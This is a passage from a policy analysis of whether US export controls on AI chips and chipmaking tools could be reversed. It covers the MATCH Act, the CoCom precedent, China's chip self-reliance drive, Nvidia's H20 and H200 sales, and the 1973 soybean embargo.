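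The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, attributes the increase to the gap between the countries' rules, which let allied companies fill orders that American ones had to refuse. This gap probably explains part of the increase. But American toolmakers were also selling heavily to China at the time, so the main cause was more likely that Chinese factories were buying whatever they could while it was still legal. If so, the fall since 2024 is partly the end of that rush and not entirely an effect of the controls.

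For lock-in, the timing of an ally's loss matters more than its cause. An ally can easily accept a control that brings forward several years of orders, because the loss comes later, when the ally's government may have changed.

### China's retaliation

Allies also risk Chinese retaliation that Washington cannot compensate them for. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rule, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. Both metals are used in chips and optical equipment, and China produces nearly all of the world's gallium. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Toyota had told Japanese officials it feared Beijing would cut off minerals for car production if Japan further tightened its controls on chipmaking tools.

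The Dutch learned in 2025 how quickly Chinese retaliation can hurt. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese firm on the Entity List. The US affiliates rule, which BIS issued in September, would have extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions, saying it was worried about the company's management. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the firm's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after China began to let shipments through.

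The Dutch intervention lasted about seven weeks. An ally with a large industry that depends on Chinese parts may be unable to hold a position for as long as the United States can. But the Dutch kept their controls on ASML's machines throughout, so Chinese pressure has not yet undone the older, more settled part of the policy.

### Pax Silica

American diplomacy with allies has mostly been about what they should stop selling, but Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is about what they should build. It covers the AI supply chain from minerals to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the founder of the Hill & Valley Forum, leads it. Early signatories of its declaration included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. The Netherlands attended the launch meeting but did not sign there. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the first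 two months of 2026.

The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding, so a member can leave without penalty, but the investments it encourages are harder to abandon. A mine or refinery outside China may take a decade to pay for itself, and it usually has higher costs than its Chinese competitors. If relations improved and buyers went back to Chinese suppliers, the owners would ask their governments for subsidies or tariffs, as American truck makers defended the chicken tax. Pax Silica could therefore give allied countries domestic groups with a stake in the rivalry, such as the owners of an Australian rare earth refinery, who would rather the world bought less from China. The tool controls have not done this, since ASML and Tokyo Electron want to sell more to China.

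None of this has to obstruct cooperation on AI safety. Governments might want a second source of minerals even if relations with China were good. Having one would make them less vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, so they may feel freer to negotiate with China.

### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress think persuasion has failed. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands, Japan and any other ally that makes key chipmaking tools a deadline for adopting controls as strict as America's. If a country missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's companies. Republicans and Democrats introduced the bill together in both chambers in April 2026.

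The original House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have required the administration to refuse all servicing of tools at listed Chinese factories. Its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, softened it later that month in the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Leaders of both chambers agreed to put yet another version in the defence bill, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

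| | Original House bill, 2 April | House substitute, late April | Defence bill version, as reported on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One-off extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Text not yet published |
| Servicing tools at restricted Chinese factories | Always refused | Licence required | US permission required |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | Text not yet published |

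If the president signed the defence bill on 20 December with the 150-day limit in it, allies would have until 19 May 2027. Senator Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, but neither chamber had voted on the combined text by 5 December.

The House substitute would extend American authority to foreign products with any American content, and to those containing chips that American technology or equipment presumably helped to make. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. BIS would also write to the chief executives of the allied toolmakers, explaining their legal obligations and the penalties for violations. A Dutch executive would then have to worry about American prosecution whatever the Dutch government decided.

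Like the Entity List, the substitute makes controls easier to impose than to remove. Once an ally has matched the American rules, the administration *may* lift its own controls on that ally's exports. If the administration finds that the ally has since weakened its rules, it *must* reimpose those controls within 60 days. The text also counts administering licences more generously as weakening.

These clauses depend on what the ally does, not on what China does. Even if Beijing accepted inspectors in its data centres, the Netherlands could not reward it with more DUV machines without triggering American controls on ASML. A tool might still come off the list if the restriction had become pointless. The substitute requires officials to consider, in their annual review, whether China or another country of concern makes comparable equipment in large numbers.

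The Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act in November. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he would raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should settle export controls by negotiation, and a senior European official said the White House had replied that the bill was Congress's initiative (葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

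Estimates of the damage to ASML vary with how officials would use their powers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, nearly all of the firm's Chinese business. JPMorgan expects the proposed controls to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%, perhaps half of its revenue from China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster.

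ChinaTalk suggests that a law could make diplomacy easier for the president, who could tell Beijing that he has no power to change it. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said he finds it useful to refer Chinese negotiators to Congress. ChinaTalk cites the Jackson–Vanik amendment as a precedent, arguing that it caused little anger in Moscow because it came from Congress. Moscow's prompt cancellation of its trade agreement makes that doubtful. The MATCH Act's controls would expire after five years under both House texts, though ChinaTalk calls them almost immutable. A president who wanted to loosen them sooner would need new legislation. Without it, one who took office in January 2029 would have to wait until late 2031, most of a term.

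### CoCom and the China differential

The United States has run an embargo with reluctant allies before. In 1949 it and several West European countries set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had a small staff in Paris, no founding treaty, and eventually 17 members, including Japan. Each government enforced the rules under its own law.

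CoCom kept lists of arms, nuclear materials and industrial goods that members agreed not to sell. Every decision needed unanimity, so any member could veto a change to the lists or another member's request to sell a listed item as an exception. This made the lists hard to shorten, but it also meant that Washington could not add goods without the agreement of countries that wanted to export more.

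After China entered the Korean War, CoCom's members adopted stricter export controls for China than for the Soviet Union. The extra controls, known as the China differential, covered about 200 items. They became harder to defend after August 1954, when the members heavily cut the Soviet list at Britain's urging but left the Chinese list unchanged. China could now buy through Moscow many goods that the West refused to sell it directly. British exporters were losing business in China, and Hong Kong, a British colony, depended on trade with it.

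Britain spent months seeking a compromise with the United States. On 30 May 1957 Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd told Parliament that Britain would apply the Soviet list to China. Most other members soon did the same. Britain openly broke with the agreed policy but stayed in CoCom and kept enforcing the rest of the embargo. The United States did not punish it. The Battle Act of 1951 let Washington cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but no president did so.

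President Dwight Eisenhower privately doubted that the differential did much good, but Congress and many of his own officials opposed relaxing it. The United States banned almost all trade with China until 1971, 14 years after the British decision. Allies made the American embargo much less effective by abandoning the differential, but they did not make the embargo easier for a president to end.

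### Exceptions for China, and the end of CoCom

Once Washington began to see China as a counterweight to Moscow, CoCom members later used exceptions to sell China goods that they still refused to the Soviet bloc. In 1975 Britain agreed to sell China Rolls-Royce Spey engines for military aircraft without seeking CoCom's approval, and the United States quietly accepted the sale. In 1985 CoCom let members approve many sales to China on their own. Governments halted further relaxation after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

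CoCom's members were able to reverse their policy towards China without replacing the committee, because exceptions, national licensing and regular reviews of the control lists let them adjust gradually. These features also helped the committee last, since a government that disliked one rule could bend it and had little reason to leave.

CoCom dissolved on 31 March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union did. Its members kept using its control lists in their national laws until a successor was ready. That successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. It names no target country, and China is not a member. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods by consensus but decide for themselves which sales to approve. If a member approves a sale of certain listed goods that another member has refused in the past three years, it has to inform the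 rest, but they cannot veto the sale.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is easy for its members to accept but adapts poorly to a new rivalry. Since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been able to block additions to the control lists. From 2024, the United States, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and others responded by adopting similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology under their own laws. There is no joint procedure for removing these controls, so each government would have to decide separately whether to lift its own.

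### How far the comparison holds

CoCom's history suggests that allies will gradually loosen any embargo that costs them more than it costs the United States. Allies face the same pressure today but have less power to act on it.

Britain could leave the China differential in 1957 because British firms were mainly subject to British law. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to apply American law to firms in allied countries, ordering the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within five months.

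By 2018 American pressure had become harder to resist. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran, the European Union forbade its companies to comply, but large ones such as the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the American financial system. ASML is similarly vulnerable because the light sources in its DUV machines come from its American subsidiary, Cymer, and many of its largest customers depend on American technology. Some Dutch members of parliament want European measures to protect the company, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), but the Iranian case suggests that such measures would do little.

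Trade with the country under export controls also matters far more to allies now than it did in the Cold War. Communist countries took only a few percent of Western Europe's exports in the 1950s, whereas ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue from China this year. China can also withhold metals and components that Western industry needs, which the Soviet Union rarely could. ChinaTalk counters that the Europeans of 1982 thought the Soviet gas pipeline vital to their energy security, while the MATCH Act threatens only particular companies, and that the alliance has survived worse quarrels, including Trump's threats to annex Greenland. Both points are fair and make an open break over chip tools unlikely, but allied officials might still enforce the rules without much energy.

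No allied government has a veto like the one CoCom's members had over American proposals to relax an export control list. A president could ease the controls on chipmaking tools without asking anyone abroad, unless Congress had put those controls into law. The Dutch and Japanese rules would stay until their own governments changed them, but companies in both countries would urge them to do so quickly.

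Getting the allies back would be much harder. A coalition that joined under threat would probably dissolve soon after the threat ended, and an American government that later changed its mind would have to threaten or pay the allies again. This cost is part of the lump sum in Dixit's model. American officials could reduce it by agreeing with allies in advance on the conditions for loosening and restoring the controls together. The three governments' 2023 understanding might contain such terms, but they have never published it, so companies and legislators cannot plan around them.

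## How China's self-reliance outlasts the controls

If Washington and its allies lifted their controls, trade would recover only as much as China chose to buy. The Chinese government has been paying for replacements for foreign chips and chipmaking tools since 2014, and since 2025 it has restricted purchases of American AI chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell.

### Why the threat of a cutoff outlasts the cutoff

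Suppose a Chinese company spends 100 a year on American chips, and Chinese chips that do the same work would cost 120. If the company had no other supplier, a sudden cutoff would cost it 200 in lost business. Paying the extra 20 is worthwhile if the company thinks the chance of a cutoff in any given year is above 10%.

In 2015, few Chinese executives would have put the risk of a cutoff that high. After the United States cut off Huawei in 2019 and 2020, many had reason to raise their estimates. Lifting a control lowers those estimates only if executives believe that no American president will soon reimpose it. Meanwhile, Chinese suppliers improve because they now have customers. If the extra cost of their chips falls from 20 to 5, buying them makes sense at any risk of a cutoff above 2.5%. A few years of controls can therefore leave companies preferring Chinese suppliers even after relations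 have improved considerably.

Real companies can also split their orders. Many buy enough Chinese chips to keep an alternative available and do the rest of their work on Nvidia's, which costs less than switching completely.

As Chinese chip firms win orders, they build factories, hire engineers and write software, which gives them more to lose if American chips return. Cambricon, a Beijing AI chip designer, had revenue of 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 and 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. Two younger rivals, Moore Threads and MetaX, listed their shares in Shanghai that December, and both closed their first day at more than five times the issue price. Their shareholders now have a financial interest in Nvidia staying out of China, as do the state funds and local governments that backed firms like these.

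### State money and the five-year plan

The main source of central government money is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. The finance ministry is its largest investor, and the six biggest state banks supplied about a third of the money for its third phase.

| Phase | Date | Capital | Share of China's GDP that year |
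|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) | 0.22% |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) | 0.21% |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | 0.25% |

These sums leave out tax breaks, cheap loans and spending by local governments, which together are probably larger. Some of the money went to waste. A Wuhan company that planned to spend 128 billion yuan on chip factories collapsed before it made any chips, and in 2022 investigators detained the head of the Big Fund on suspicion of corruption. The government replaced managers and, in 2024, raised the fund's largest phase yet.

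*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that the five-year plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 already made technological self-reliance a national priority. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted proposals for the current plan (2026–2030), which call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. A five-year plan does not bind private companies, but it directs ministries, state banks and local officials to fund its priorities. A Chinese leader who wanted to slow the chip drive in 2027 would have to reverse instructions that thousands of officials were already carrying out.

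### Purchasing rules

Money creates suppliers, but they also need buyers, and the government has steered buyers in several ways.

Since January 2026, Chinese officials comparing bids for government contracts have deducted 20% from the price of products made in China. A Chinese-made server priced at 120 is treated as costing 96, less than an imported one priced at 100. Foreign companies with factories in China can qualify too, so the rule favours Chinese production more than Chinese ownership.

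State-funded data centres face a stricter rule. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new ones to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. In December it reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, with some leeway for advanced production lines where no Chinese tool was suitable. According to the Financial Times, some provinces also halved the electricity bills of data centres that used Chinese chips, because those chips need more power for the same work.

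The government could withdraw most of this guidance in a day. But much of it is unpublished, so if American negotiators obtained a promise to end it, they could check only by watching whether orders recovered. And a data centre that has installed Huawei's servers will probably keep them for several years, even if the guidance changes.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC is China's most advanced chip manufacturer. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes its 7-nanometre chips on older machines, printing layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's best AI processors were usable, up from 20% a year earlier. A factory with a 40% yield has to process 1.5 times as many wafers as one with a 60% yield to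 get the same number of working chips.

Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, does about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 80% as many as an H200. Its memory supplies data at about two-thirds the speed. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them and, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, delivers about 1.7 times the compute of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system while using almost four times the electricity.

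Quantity is the bigger problem. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. In December 2025, Chris McGuire, a former US official, estimated that Huawei's 2026 production would provide about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. McGuire wants to keep the controls, but he made generous assumptions about Huawei's output, so his bias probably did not lower the estimate much.

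Demand for chips in China is well ahead of supply. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Tian and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst at the investment bank Maybank who said that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. The waiting time is much stronger evidence about AI than the capacity figure, which is weak because SMIC also makes large numbers of simple chips for phones and appliances.

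### The cost of leaving Nvidia's software

A Chinese developer that gets enough Huawei chips still has to make its software run on them. Nvidia launched CUDA, its system for programming its chips, in 2006. Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, a free programming tool, and never write CUDA code directly. On Nvidia chips, PyTorch passes each calculation to libraries of ready-made routines that Nvidia has tuned for its hardware. Huawei supplies its own equivalent of these libraries, CANN, and an adapter that connects PyTorch to it.

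Standard routines in principle let a developer move a model to another chip by changing a few lines of code, but the work they don't cover is expensive. Engineers have to rewrite the routines they built by hand for Nvidia chips. Small differences in how two chips round numbers can accumulate over weeks of training until the model stops improving, and engineers have to find the source. Training also runs on thousands of chips at once, so the software has to recover when one fails. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, with Huawei engineers on site, could not complete a training run on Ascend chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips to run the finished model, which is easier because the model no longer changes.

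Nvidia said on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that chips it had shipped six years earlier were still in full use because it kept improving the software. Nvidia has an interest in making this claim, but its old chips do hold their value unusually well.

Suppose that moving a laboratory's software from Nvidia to Huawei chips costs 30 units, and that the laboratory will use the converted software for five years. The move is worthwhile only if Huawei's chips save the laboratory more than 6 units a year. After the move, Nvidia would have to be cheaper by a similar margin to win the laboratory back. This is the kind of hysteresis that Dixit modeled.

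Returning to Nvidia is probably easier than leaving, though. The old Nvidia code still exists, and far more engineers know CUDA than CANN. Large Chinese companies have also kept up their Nvidia software because they rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The November 2026 rule on remote access removes much of that reason. If it works as BIS intends, it will push Chinese developers to put their best engineers on Huawei's software, and returning to Nvidia will become harder each year.

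### The H20, April 2025 to January 2026

The H20 did calculations much more slowly than the H100, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. In the quarter to April 2025, H20 sales reached $4.6 billion, according to NVIDIA (2025). On 9 April the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip in China, and sales stopped.

Washington changed its position in July, and on the 31st the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports the complaint that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) noted that American lawmakers had been calling for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that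 the H20 had any such "backdoor", and no one has publicly shown that it did. Still, the lawmakers' idea, which now appears in the Chip Security Act, gave Chinese regulators a plausible reason to be suspicious.

The US government granted licences that summer, but customers bought little under them. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, almost 99% less than in the quarter to April. The company told investors that large orders never arrived, and blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. By the end of its financial year in January 2026, it had made only about $60 million under the licences, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

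The 15% share of revenue that Trump demanded may have put some buyers off, but it cannot explain a 99% fall. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration had published no rule requiring the payment.

### The H200, December 2025 to November 2026

The H200 was a much better offer than the H20, with more than six times its speed. Trump opened the way for sales in December 2025, and in February 2026 Nvidia received its first licence, for small amounts. The chips had to pass through the United States for inspection, which made them subject to a 25% tariff. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, but none had arrived.

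In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that some H200s had finally shipped to China but that the number was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That same month the Chinese government began to relent. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that officials planned to let selected firms buy limited numbers if they could explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts saw this as a way to ease a shortage of training chips while domestic chipmakers caught up. Officials wanted the firms to train models on H200s and run them on Chinese chips, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

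By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October. In mid-November, it said it had stopped shipping them and was forecasting no more such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

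| Quarter | American policy | Chinese policy | Licensed or permitted sales to China | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To April 2025 | H20 legal until 9 April | Purchases unrestricted | $4.6 billion | 12% |
| To October 2025 | H20 under licence | Officials discourage purchases | about $50 million | 0.1% |
| To October 2026 | H200 under licence | Officials approve limited purchases | $2.4 billion | 2% |

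Sales in the second and third of these quarters moved with Chinese policy. The American government was issuing licences in both.

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy around 90,000 H200s, or a tenth of what Washington had approved. Some companies may have padded their requests because they expected officials to cut them. Even so, Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark about "a paucity of orders" is misleading if it suggests that Chinese firms did not want the chips.

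According to two anonymous people, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Chinese permission to cross the border. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the previous quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the estimate is too high.

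### What the two chips show about reversal in effect

The United States fully or largely reversed its controls on both chips on paper, but not in practice. Trade in the H20 almost vanished, and trade in the H200 reached about half of the H20's earlier level for one quarter before stopping.

The Chinese government may have turned the chips away to protect Chinese chipmakers. The way it rationed the H200 fits this explanation well: firms could buy American chips for training, which Chinese chips do badly, but had to use Chinese chips for running models, which they do acceptably. A government worried mainly about backdoors would have been at least as reluctant to allow the H200 for training its most valuable models as for running them. Chinese officials may also have expected the United States to change its mind again and not wanted their companies to depend on the chips when it did. Commerce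 Secretary Lutnick had said openly that dependence was the aim.

The second explanation would make the restrictions a reasonable precaution and not lock-in, at least so far. Distinguishing the two explanations would take an American offer that Chinese officials believed would last, and there has never been one. The licences were subject to limits, inspections and a tariff, and members of Congress tried throughout to ban the sales. Nvidia decided to stop five days after Huang resigned, so pressure in Washington may explain the decision as well as anything in Beijing does. The H20 and H200 are the best test available, but only of a grudging and revocable reopening, and a stable one might have gone better.

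There is also good evidence that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no special licence, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. Nvidia also reported that customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought $7.9 billion of its products in the quarter to July 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, although hardly any H200s had reached the mainland by then. That figure includes gaming cards and, because Nvidia counts sales by the customer's headquarters, chips that went to data centres abroad. Chinese buyers would probably return quickly if their government let them. If so, the obstacle is state policy and the interests behind it, which Beijing could change with one decision more easily than it could change the habits of many engineering teams.

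### What Chinese chipmaking adds in Rhodium's scenarios

In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the American advantage in compute in 2030 depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Under a transactional approach, in which Chinese developers rent chips from American cloud companies, the advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5 times, or to 3 times if Chinese production grows fast. Under strict enforcement, which would include withdrawing the H200 licences, the advantage reaches 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it rises to 17 times, or falls to 5 times if Chinese production grows fast.

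The figures below invert these ratios to show Beijing's perspective, giving the compute available to Chinese firms if American compute in 2030 is 100.

| | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows fast | Gain from fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 20 | 33 | 13 |
| Strict enforcement | 6 | 20 | 14 |

China gains about the same from successful chipmaking under either American policy. A Chinese planner who accepted these figures would want to push the chip drive whatever Washington did, so an American offer to loosen the controls would not by itself be a reason to stop. If the drive fails, strict enforcement leaves China with 6 instead of 20, and a cautious government would probably spend more to avoid that.

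This calculation assumes that American compute would be the same in all four cases and uses rounded published ratios, so the two gains could easily differ by several points in either direction.

Rhodium Group thinks a muddle is more likely than either scenario. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing fortunes of Trump's technology advisers to keep the United States from committing to either course, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. This may be worse than both scenarios for anyone who wants to keep cooperation possible. Chinese firms would still face the threat of being cut off, so they would keep investing in domestic alternatives, but the controls would leak too much to give the United States a long lead.

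### Did the controls create the drive?

Critics of the controls, including Huang, say that American restrictions created the Chinese competitors that now make the restrictions pointless. Supporters answer that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway and that its shortage of chips shows that the controls are working.

The dates favour the supporters' argument. The Big Fund began eight years before the October 2022 controls. Made in China 2025, the government's industrial plan of May 2015, aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Relative to the economy, the Big Fund's size hardly changed between its 2014 and 2019 phases, although the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List in between, and it rose only modestly in 2024. However, American restrictions began before 2019, so Chinese planners had some grounds for their worries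 before the AI controls existed. In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply chips for a Chinese supercomputer, and in 2018 it nearly shut down the Chinese telecoms company ZTE by cutting it off from American parts for about three months.

The results support the critics. Despite the state's spending, factories in China supplied only about 16% of the chips China used in 2020, according to the market research firm IC Insights, and foreign companies owned many of those factories. Chinese phone makers and cloud companies preferred foreign chips, and Chinese chip factories preferred foreign tools. The state could fund Chinese suppliers but could not easily make successful private companies rely on them, as the controls later did. Huawei had been one of the world's largest buyers of American chips, but after 2020 it put its money and engineers into Chinese production.

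Jin and colleagues offer statistical evidence for a related change. They counted how often developers copied open AI software projects on GitHub around major American policy announcements. Copies of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 a week per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones, and the gap was widest around chip controls. Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save compute after 2022. These are correlations, and the Chinese increase is only about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. Interest in language models was also rising everywhere in those years, and copying software is very different from making chips. The study weakly supports the critics' view but does not establish it.

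Chinese firms are short of chips, partly because of their own government. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier. Tencent's president said that the November rule would set back everyone in China, and Alibaba's chief executive said that the company might scale back its expansion of data centres. Kok and colleagues cite estimates that Chinese firms would have about a million H100s' worth of compute abroad at the end of 2026, roughly 30% of their total. The Chinese government has not let in the H200s in Hong Kong, which would add almost a fifth to the firms' total compute if there are 600,000 of them.

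Both sides can be right, because shortages slow Chinese AI developers now and make Chinese chips more profitable to produce. Most likely, Chinese policy started the drive for self-reliance and funded it early on, but the money achieved little until the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers. If so, the controls are responsible for much of the drive's success.

Whether the controls caused China's self-reliance drive matters less for reversibility than participants in the dispute suppose. Lifting the controls will not end the drive if they did not cause it, and may not end it even if they did, because the factories and customers now exist. The cause does affect what an American negotiator could offer. China might slow the drive in return for a guaranteed supply of chips if its main motive is fear of another cutoff, but it would not if it is pursuing a long-standing national ambition.

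### The soybean embargo of 1973

The soybean trade provides a longer record of what happens after a supplier cuts off its customers. In the year to June 1973, American soybean prices more than tripled, partly because the Soviet Union had bought huge amounts of grain and the catch of Peruvian anchovies, another source of animal feed, had collapsed. To hold down food prices at home, President Richard Nixon's administration banned soybean exports on 27 June. Within days it replaced the ban with licences that let exporters ship half of their outstanding orders, and by October it had lifted those limits.

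Japan bought around 90% of its soybeans from the United States and used them for staples such as tofu and soy sauce. The shock lasted only a few months, but the Japanese government looked for other suppliers and agreed with Brazil to develop farmland in the Cerrado, a vast savanna whose acidic soil farmers had thought nearly useless. The joint programme ran from 1979 to 2001 and opened up about 345,000 hectares. Brazil grew about 5 million tonnes of soybeans in 1973 and more than 170 million in 2025. It is now the world's largest producer and exporter, well ahead of the United States.

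This story often serves as a warning about export controls, usually in a version that overstates the embargo's role. Brazilian soybean output had already more than tripled between 1970 and 1973. Two months before the embargo, Brazil founded Embrapa, the public research agency that bred soybeans for the tropics and worked out how to treat Cerrado soil with lime. Cheap land and subsidised credit also helped, as did a weaker currency and lower export taxes from the late 1990s, but Chinese demand after 2000 helped most. The Japanese programme covered less than 1% of the land on which Brazil grows soybeans today. Its influence came mostly from showing other farmers and lenders that farming the Cerrado could be profitable.

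Japan still buys about 70% of its imported soybeans from the United States, so the embargo did not permanently end most of that trade. Its lasting effect was that a second large supplier was available when another buyer wanted one.

That buyer was China. In July 2018 it put a 25% tariff on American soybeans in retaliation for Trump's tariffs.

| Share of China's soybean imports | 2017 | 2018 | 2024 |
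|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Brazil | 53% | 75% | 71% |

China began to waive the tariff in 2020 as part of a trade deal. Its purchases of American soybeans rose for a while, but the American share never returned to its 2017 level. In the truce of late 2025, China promised to buy 25 million tonnes a year until 2028, about a quarter less than it bought in 2017.

The American share of China's soybean imports stayed low after trade restrictions ended because Brazilian farmers had cleared more land and kept farming it. This happened even though one country's beans are almost the same as another's and switching back costs an importer very little. Chinese buyers have a stronger reason to return to American chips, since they still prefer Nvidia's products. But China now has its own chipmakers to protect, and letting in more American chips takes business from Huawei. Soybean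 imports pose less of a conflict because China grows only a small part of the soybeans it uses, so buying more from the United States mainly means buying less from Brazil.

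## How the means of cooperating decay

Unlike trade in soybeans, an agreement on AI needs officials with the authority to make it, experts who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and a way for each country to check on the other. These take years to put in place, and they can disappear while both presidents still say they want to cooperate.

### The security dilemma

A government that arms itself for protection can frighten its neighbour into arming too, and then take the neighbour's weapons as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up poorer and no safer, although neither wanted a contest. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this security dilemma in 1978, arguing that it is worst when governments cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. A country that can buy purely defensive weapons makes itself safer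 without alarming its neighbours.

AI comes close to the worst case for cooperation. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its purpose. If a short lead in automating AI research is decisive, moving first also brings a large reward.

Even safety measures can look hostile to the other side. American companies that let government agencies test their models may reinforce Beijing's belief that they are becoming part of the American security state, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing. When Chinese researchers argue that nobody can judge a model's safety without access to it, officials in Washington may suspect an attempt to obtain American technology. In the H20 dispute, tracking features that could help verify an agreement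 made Chinese regulators suspicious.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A Chinese official could say the same about the Americans, and each would be right as long as the other believed it. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the remark and offers an optimistic reading, in which a Chinese offer to cooperate would change American thinking, and a pessimistic one, in which it would change nothing.

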